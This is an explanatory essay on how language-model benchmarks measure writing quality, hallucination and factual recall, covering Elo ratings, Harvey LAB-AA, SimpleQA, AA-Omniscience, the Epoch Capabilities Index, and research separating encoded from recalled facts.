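In the medical test MLCR-AA, a model answers questions about synthetic patient records of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. Three judge models check whether each answer is complete and whether anything in it contradicts the record. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis found no contradiction in 98.9 per cent of the answers from GPT-6.2 Sol, the most accurate model. But an answer must also be complete to pass, and one of the leading models passed only 61.1 per cent of the time. On this test, the best models rarely misreport what they have read but often leave out something important.

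### Blind comparisons and Elo ratings

Writing has no official answer to check against, so evaluators usually ask which of two pieces is better. In a blind comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same task without the models' names. Users of LMArena, a public website, vote in such comparisons. *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, describes a similar system in which legal experts compare answers to legal tasks.

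Evaluators turn the votes into ratings with a formula from chess, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56, or 64 per cent, of the comparisons.

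In January 2026, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported ratings from GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and other work typical of 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 was rated 1428, Claude Opus 4.5 1399 and GLM-4.7 1185. These ratings imply that GPT-5.2 should beat Claude Opus 4.5 54 per cent of the time and GLM-4.7 80 per cent of the time.

Artificial Analysis calculates all the GDPval-AA ratings together, rather than updating them after each game as chess federations do. It chooses the values that best fit the whole set of results, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one point on the scale. In June 2026 it set the level of human experts at 1000, and by October it had switched to fixing one DeepSeek model at 1600. A rating of 1428 from January therefore can't be compared with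 a rating from November.

The judges are often language models too. Artificial Analysis picks each GDPval-AA judge at random from three models by different developers, to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. The judge also receives the task's reference files, so it can detect some factual errors.

AA-Briefcase, another set of workplace tasks, uses separate comparisons to assess the quality of the analysis and the professionalism of the presentation. Content is graded against a rubric, but the judge applying it sees only the finished work. The judge is told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but not to fail a citation because its contents can't be confirmed. A well-formed citation could therefore pass even if the source doesn't support the claim.

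Length can also distort these judgements. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trust longer explanations more, even when they are no more accurate. A longer answer also has more chances to satisfy a rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to health questions, corrects for length by subtracting 2.99 percentage points from a reply's score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adding points at the same rate for shorter replies.

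### When one falsehood costs all the marks

Harvey found in its studies that hallucinations strongly affected which of two otherwise thorough answers lawyers preferred. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with Harvey, therefore gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

The model works through 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. For each task, it reads the case documents and writes a memo, contract revision or other legal work. Three judge models mark the work against a rubric, which typically has about 55 criteria. The task's score is the share of judges that find the work meets every criterion.

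Another model lists statements that contradict the documents, credit them with something they do not contain, or make specific claims about the case without any basis in them. A further check reviews each item on the list and dismisses weak accusations. If a material hallucination survives, the task scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives these results among others:

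| Model, at its highest thinking setting | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but came tenth because its work contained so many falsehoods.

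Final scores are low mainly because the work must meet every criterion. If a model had a 94.4 per cent chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, and its failures were independent, it would meet all of them only 4 per cent of the time. Astra for Law does better than this because its failures cluster in certain tasks.

### Why scores are hard to compare

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis removed three saturated tests from its index. On one, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 96.7. When scores are this high, an ambiguous question or a faulty official answer can affect them more than any difference between the models. Evaluators respond by writing harder questions or removing easy ones. When Artificial Analysis adopted a new version of the physics test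 CritPt, it left out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt.

A high score may also mean that a model saw the questions in training, which researchers call contamination. Radford and colleagues looked for it in 2019 by searching GPT-2's training text for runs of eight words that also appeared in the tests. About 15 per cent of the news documents in CoQA, a reading test, were already in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. The overlap raised its score on CoQA as a whole by between half a point and one point. GPT-2 could not have memorised the answers, because CoQA came out after the training text was collected. The training text also contained the whole of *The Jungle Book*, which was part of another reading test, so the researchers reported results on a different set of questions from that test.

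Keeping some questions private makes contamination less likely. It also lets testers check for it, because a model that has trained on the published questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, shows almost no such gap across 86 models.

New versions of a test can make progress look like decline. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2 per cent. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 7.2 per cent on a newer version of the test. The July version had no hallucination check, used a single judge and had slightly different tasks, so the two scores don't show which model is better. Changing the models that mark the answers can also change the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the marking models for several of its tests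 in August, scores rose slightly although the models taking the tests were the same.

Two organisations can also run the same benchmark differently. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another version of Harvey's legal test, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first in November with 27.1 per cent. That model is not in Artificial Analysis's top fifteen.

Scores depend on how much thinking a model does, which users can usually adjust. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1 per cent on Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 at the medium setting, 13.3 at high, 12.8 at extra high and 15.0 at maximum. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 8.6 per cent at maximum. The new model looks 6.4 points better if both use the maximum setting, but half a point worse if it is set to medium and the old model stays at maximum. At medium, the new model cost $2.49 per task, compared with $13.67 for the old model at maximum, so it is the better choice on a fixed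 budget.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Because evaluators keep replacing tests, an old model and a new one may have no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates a single score for each model from whatever tests it has taken. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

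C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

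For example, suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, and each scored 50 per cent. A third model, with a capability of 150, took both and scored 73 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula gives a difficulty of 140 for the easy test and 160 for the hard one. The old model's capability is therefore 140 and the new model's is 160, although their scores were identical. In practice the program also has to estimate the slopes, which requires many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests.

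The same formula shows why saturated tests are of little use. With a slope of 0.1, raising a model's capability from 10 to 20 points above the difficulty lifts its score from 73 to 88 per cent, but raising it from 40 to 50 points above lifts the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent.

On this scale, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, GPT-4.1 138, GPT-5 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, 159. Epoch's uncertainty range is 156 to 166 for GPT-5.5 and 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, so it is unclear which of the two ranks higher. GPT-4o's range ends at 133, well below both.

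Epoch also gives each model one score regardless of its thinking setting, so GPT-5.5 scores 159 at both low and extra high. The formula treats capability as one quantity, although a model may improve at mathematics and not at reading. A higher index score is good evidence that a model has become more capable overall, but it cannot show whether the model reads better, writes better or recalls more facts.

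### Better reading without more stored facts

Reading tests supply the facts a model needs. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, which provides a passage, but correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of questions on a test without one. The tests are scored differently, but the gap is large, and the "knowledgeless" models of Cohen and colleagues showed the same pattern more starkly, reading well but recalling almost no facts. A higher score on AA-LCR likewise means a model is better at finding and combining statements in documents. If a company's report overstated its revenue, the answer marked correct would repeat the false figure.

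The hallucination check in Harvey LAB-AA is stricter, but it too compares the work only with the documents. A memo that described the case accurately but misstated the law would pass, because the check doesn't cover citations to statutes and court decisions. A specific claim about the case that had no basis in the documents could fail even if it were true.

Blind comparisons measure factual knowledge even less directly. A model can win more of them by organising its material better, and a judge who cannot check a claim may prefer the version that states it more smoothly.

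Better reading can still make a model's answers more accurate. An assistant that searches the web will make fewer mistakes if it reads the results more carefully, even if its parameters encode no more facts than before.

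## How much better have models become at recalling facts?

Models' scores on tests of factual recall without documents or a search tool have risen steeply since 2019, both because models recall more facts and because they decline questions they would once have got wrong.

### From missing words to quiz questions

The LAMA benchmark, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, turned facts into sentences with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". Each model ranked the words in its vocabulary and scored a point if the right one came first. The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for about 32 per cent of the facts in the largest part of the test. Every answer had to be a single token, which ruled out most full names and dates. The models also had no way to abstain, because some word always ranked first.

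OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on whole questions. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 4.1 per cent on Natural Questions without the Wikipedia passages. A year later, GPT-3 scored 14.6 per cent when given only the question, and 29.9 per cent when also given other questions with their answers. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, such examples raised its score from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent. The examples showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give but did not change its parameters, so its recall scores did not depend only on the facts it had stored.

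Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that both tests had become too easy for leading models by 2024. They introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA as a replacement, and Kalai and colleagues later used its short questions to study guessing.

### How SimpleQA works

A typical SimpleQA question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should never change. The question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. Because this left out the easy questions, a score of 40 per cent doesn't mean that a model can recall 40 per cent of facts in general.

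A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two answers disagreed. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the remaining questions, and estimated from the disagreements that about 3 per cent of the test was faulty. Some sources contradict each other, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve.

Another language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the first results, GPT-4o was right on 38.2 per cent of the questions, wrong on 60.8 per cent and declined to answer 1 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 28.9 per cent, wrong on 36.1 per cent and declined 35 per cent. GPT-4o got more questions right overall, but when Claude answered, it was right 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o.

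Wei and colleagues combined the two percentages into an F-score, using the same kind of average as the CoQA reading test. If a model answers c questions correctly and i incorrectly out of n, the formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + c + i)

Each extra answer adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score, and a correct one also adds 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4, so any guess with more than about a 19 per cent chance of being right would have raised its expected score. The researchers acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggested subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

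They also had models answer each question 100 times. The more often a model gave its most frequent answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for o1-preview the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a figure, the figure was consistently too high. The frequency of a model's answers was thus a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence.

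### Cleaner questions and forced answers

SimpleQA had 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, nearly 3 per cent of the test. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates like these, checked conflicting sources and balanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions. It also set an acceptable range for numerical answers. For example, the official number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, but an answer of 8,333, previously marked wrong, is now marked correct. Allowing a range was enough on its own to raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

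Two of the results show how much a model's willingness to answer matters:

| Model | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% |

Gemini answered almost three times as many questions correctly, but the two models were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted. Neither comparison is fair to both models, because Claude Opus 4 would presumably have got some of the declined questions right, but probably fewer than 54 per cent of them, since it is likely to have declined the ones it found hardest.

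Epoch AI tried to remove this difference in how often models decline to answer. Before August 2026, it gave each model the questions without further instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. Epoch then tried nine ways of telling models not to abstain, chose one, and retired the old scores. The new scores are better evidence of what a model can recall, but they don't measure how often it would mislead someone who had not told it to guess.

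The best scores have kept rising. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports scores on the recall part of another Google test of 76.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8 for GPT-5 and 30.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Abstention may account for much of Claude's gap, since Epoch found that other Claude models of that generation often declined to answer. Researchers have also extended the method to other languages. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) tested more than 40 models on questions in Chinese.

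These tests all measure recall only if the model cannot search. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.

### The questions in AA-Omniscience

The most detailed current test of recall is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains:

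- business
- humanities and social sciences
- health
- law
- software engineering
- science, engineering and mathematics

GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure they were hard enough. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues note that using GPT-5 to write the questions might favour models from the same family.

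Before each question, the model is told to give just the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then gives the response one of four marks. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty about the value counts as not attempted.

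A model can mention the right answer and still get no credit. In one example from the marking instructions, the question is who first proposed "fake barns", a thought experiment in epistemology, and the official answer is Carl Ginet. A response along the lines of "I don't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet" counts as not attempted.

### Three measures from the same answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The three measures are

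accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. It uses the penalty scheme that Wei and colleagues suggested, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

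The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are false.

Accuracy and net score determine the hallucination rate. In spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 was new, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed its accuracy as 57 per cent and its net score as 20. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so GPT-5.5 got 57 − 20 = 37 per cent of the questions wrong. The hallucination rate is the wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, which were 100 − 57 = 43 per cent, so GPT-5.5's rate was 37/43, or 86 per cent.

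Claude Fable 5.2, which led the test in late 2026, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67 at its maximum thinking setting. It was therefore wrong on 12 per cent of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 12/21, or 57 per cent. Because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true rate could be between about 51 and 63 per cent.

Two models can give wrong answers equally often and have very different hallucination rates, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. With thinking turned on, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave wrong answers to about 22 per cent of the original questions. But Gemini got 55 per cent right and Haiku 17 per cent, so Gemini's hallucination rate was about a half and Haiku's about a quarter. Despite Haiku's lower rate, its definite answers were right only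 45 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for Gemini.

### The change since November 2025

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would score by abstaining from every question. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 per cent, so it answered about 49 per cent of the questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10.

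Later versions of the results can be ordered by the models they list. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place early in 2026, before GPT-5.5 existed. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had added Claude Fable 5.1. The last results on the original questions, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, put GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44. The table shows some of the scores over this period, with the wrong answers calculated from the other figures.

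| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
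| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

On the original questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year, and the best accuracy rose from 39 to 67 per cent. Differences of a point or two mean little, since Grok 4's own accuracy was 39 per cent at launch and 41 per cent in the early 2026 results.

The 62-point difference between the best net scores, 4.8 and 67, isn't a reliable measure of improvement because Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions.

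Removing easy questions lowers scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, or 60 per cent. If the testers remove 2,000 questions that it always gets right, it answers 1,600 of 4,000 correctly, or 40 per cent. Most models did score lower on v1.1, so the 62-point difference probably understates the improvement. But correcting official answers can raise scores, because a model gains a mark if the old official answer was wrong and its own was right. Nobody can say how large the improvement is without a score for Claude Fable 5.2 on the original questions.

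### Recalling more and guessing less

A model can improve its net score by recalling more facts or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro almost entirely by declining more of these questions. Its net score doubled even though its accuracy fell slightly, from 55.9 to 55.3 per cent, because wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per cent of all questions.

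Gemini 3.1 Pro must have been able to separate the questions it was likely to get right from the others, even if far from perfectly. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined questions at random until its wrong answers fell to 22 per cent, its right answers would have fallen in proportion, to about 31 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly as many right answers as Gemini 3 Pro.

Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 per cent, up from 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 per cent, up from 63.6). The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the two models' net scores were level. Reporting only the accuracy or only the hallucination rate would therefore have given a misleading picture of the overall change.

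Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at high. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places for net score at different settings, and the third of those scored 64, so Carbon's net score can't be more than 64. Since Carbon gave so few wrong answers, it must have got at most about 66 per cent of the questions right. Fable 5.2 got 79 per cent right, but it was wrong on 12 per cent of all questions, compared with no more than about 4 per cent for Carbon. Which model is better depends on whether the user would rather have an answer or avoid a false one.

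A low hallucination rate does not show that a model recalls many facts. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the final results on the original questions, at 1 per cent. Another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on v1.1, at 8 per cent. Models of this size recall few facts of the kind the test covers, but they can still decline to answer. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index and gives accuracy twice the weight.

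### Size, rare facts and thinking

Larger models recall more. Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between accuracy and the number of parameters among models whose developers publish the parameters. Google's Gemma 3 family shows the pattern, since its members differ mainly in size:

| Gemma 3 model | Parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.27 billion | 0.9% | 32% |
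| 1B | 1 billion | 3.6% | 84% |
| 4B | 4 billion | 7.8% | 99% |
| 27B | 27 billion | 12.5% | 90% |

The largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and about 14 times its accuracy. The hallucination rate does not improve steadily with size. When the 4B model didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer, while the smallest model more often gave a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) likewise noted at launch that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less.

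Factors other than size also affect accuracy. Larger models tend to train on more text, which could account for some of the difference. Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so the link between size and accuracy is hardest to check for the most accurate models.

Models also recall well-known facts better than obscure ones. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found a large gap in accuracy between questions about the most popular quarter of subjects and those about the least popular quarter, in tests of GPT-4 and other models from 2023. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which predicts errors on facts that appear only once in the training text. A model's score on a test therefore depends heavily on how obscure the questions are.

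Thinking raises accuracy without any change in model size. GPT-5 got 28 per cent of the original AA-Omniscience questions right at its minimal thinking setting, 37 per cent at low, 39 per cent at medium and 41 per cent at high. Its parameters were the same each time, so it cannot have stored more facts at the higher settings. Some of its failures at the minimal setting must therefore have involved facts, or clues to them, that its parameters already encoded. Calderon and Yona (2026) point out in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish such failures from cases where the fact is missing from the parameters.

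### What a score can establish

An accuracy of 79 per cent on 3,000 questions means about 2,370 right answers, too many to have been guessed when most are exact names, dates or numbers. Since the models had no search tool or documents, their parameters must encode many of these facts, or enough related information to work them out. This is much stronger evidence of stored facts than fluent writing is.

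The score is still a rate of matches with an answer key on questions chosen to be hard, not the share of all facts that a model can recall. Results also differ widely between subjects, which one overall figure doesn't show. When the test launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. An answer marked wrong also isn't always false. In one example from the marking instructions, the question is which version of a program introduced a feature, and the official answer is 1.5.0. The instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect, though they describe it as "correct but incomplete".

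Even a perfect score would not settle whether the model knows anything. A database containing the 3,000 questions and their answers would get every one right, but few people would say it knew the law or medicine in them. Hawthorne's teacher, who counts every student who answers "Vienna" as knowing the answer, can at least assume that the students have beliefs, whereas it is disputed whether language models have any.

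It isn't always clear which model a score describes, either, because Anthropic's safety system passes some requests for Claude Fable to a different model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8 per cent of the index tasks it gave to Claude Fable 5, including some AA-Omniscience questions, which went to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2's score of 79 per cent was also measured with this rerouting switched on, so some of the right answers may have come from another model.

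## When a model answers wrongly, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because its parameters do not encode the fact, or because they encode it but the model fails to produce it. GPT-5's improvement with more thinking suggests that some errors are of the second kind. Calderon and Yona compare the two causes to empty shelves and lost keys, and they designed an experiment to distinguish them. A developer can add missing facts with a larger model or more training text, but errors of the second kind call for better use of what the model already stores.

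### How to test for a stored fact

Developers of leading models publish neither the parameters nor the training text, so outsiders have to infer what a model has stored from its answers. Calderon and Yona tried to recreate the context in which a fact probably appeared during training. They used Wikipedia, which most developers train on, and chose facts that link two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where Oasis played their first gig. The answer to a direct question is whichever of the two the Wikipedia text mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is the one it mentions first.

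Their benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each:

- Two questions test encoding. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words. In one version it continues the sentence, and in the other a question replaces the last sentence.
- Four questions test knowledge, without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one more natural wording.
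- The last four are multiple-choice versions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to remove any with more than one answer. It also had to avoid facts that a reader could guess from the passage. The researchers then checked the results by hand and discarded fewer than 2 per cent.

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1. A question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

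where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Partial answers and abstentions don't count. A fact is "encoded" if at least one of the two encoding questions has a grade above 0.5, and "known" if all four knowledge questions do. The encoding questions always run without thinking, so that the model cannot work out an answer it has not stored. The knowledge questions run both with and without it.

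Suppose a model gives these responses about Oasis without thinking:

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Partial | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the Wikipedia sentence | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Answer a question after the passage | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The same question, reworded | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
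| The same question, reworded | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |

The fact counts as encoded because the first grade is above 0.5. The last grade is too low for it to count as known, even though the model was right in 21 of its 32 attempts at the knowledge questions. If thinking raised the last grade to 0.75 and left the other three unchanged, the fact would count as recalled only with thinking.

### What the models had stored

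Calderon and Yona tested thirteen models from OpenAI and Google and collected about 4.5 million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without thinking, and 11 or 12 per cent with thinking. In more than 70 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.2, a slightly newer model, had encoded the fact but could not recall it.

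Smaller models lacked far more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not answer questions about fell from 85 per cent at one billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. But many of the newly encoded facts were hard to recall. The share of facts that a Gemma model had encoded but could not recall peaked at 40 per cent without thinking and 33 per cent with it.

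Some of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions, since a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to be encoded but all four to be known. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, and the Wikipedia passage made no difference. It would still encode 99 per cent of the facts and know 66 per cent, which is close to the real figures. In practice, a model tends to pass or fail tests of the same fact together, which makes this artificial gap smaller but probably doesn't eliminate it.

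The effect of thinking is better evidence that the distinction is real. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models built for it had encoded but did not know, compared with at most 20 per cent of facts that were not encoded. In the imaginary model, encoding would make no difference to whether thinking recovered a fact. But the results would also fit a single scale of how firmly a model has learned a fact, with "encoded" as a low threshold and "known" as a high one. In that case, there would be no sharp line between facts that are missing and facts that are out of reach.

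The 95 to 98 per cent figure applies to facts from Wikipedia, which are fairly prominent and often copied elsewhere on the web. It is weak evidence about the more specialised facts in a recall benchmark such as AA-Omniscience.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models were worst at recalling the facts they had encoded when those facts came from unpopular pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth, a difference of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones without thinking and 63.3 per cent of the unpopular ones, a difference of 21 points. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' theory about facts that appear only once in training, because a rarely read page may still have many copies in the training text.

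GPT-5 also recalled fewer of the facts it encoded when the questions were reversed (74 per cent) than when they were direct (82.9 per cent). Rewording a question without reversing it had no detectable effect.

The trouble with reversed questions was much more severe in earlier models. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, each worded in 30 ways. When the description always came before the name in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name always came first, the model answered correctly 50 per cent of the time in the trained order and never in reverse. When asked the reverse question, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.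 Neither larger models nor more training text helped. Models could easily make the reversal when the sentence was in the prompt, so they had the logical skill it required.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. Asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When given the parent, it named the child 33 per cent of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

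Calderon and Yona think the reversal curse occurs because models fail to recall facts they have stored. In their multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the thirteen models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer. This goes a little further than the result, because a model can answer a multiple-choice reverse question using only the association from band to club. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can check each band in turn against the Boardwalk.

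Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give another reason for doubt. They hid words during training so that a model sometimes had to predict the name that came first in a sentence from what followed it. On invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 45 per cent for a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 86 per cent for BERT-large. When they never hid that name, accuracy returned to zero. They then compared the models' activations, the numbers that each layer calculates, for a fact and its reverse. In Gemma, the change in activations from a fact to its reverse looked no different from the change to an unrelated fact. The fact and its reverse seemed to be stored separately, although the researchers could not rule out a more complicated link.

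If leading models work the same way, they may store "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" as two separate items, one linking Oasis to the Boardwalk and one linking the Boardwalk to Oasis. The encoding test checks only one of them, so a model could pass it without having stored the reverse.

### How thinking helps a model find a fact

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of unpopular facts and 11 points to its recall of popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. This is surprising because a question like where Oasis first played doesn't require several steps of reasoning.

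Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps a model recall facts. In their first experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent. The repeated words carried no information, so the benefit came from the extra calculation the model does for each added token. Real thinking helped more, and padding beyond about 2,000 tokens made results on SimpleQA Verified worse.

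In the second experiment, the researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the same model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Recalling related facts makes the right one easier to reach, as somebody might remember a band's first venue by going through the clubs in its home city. But when the model invented a fact while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be false.

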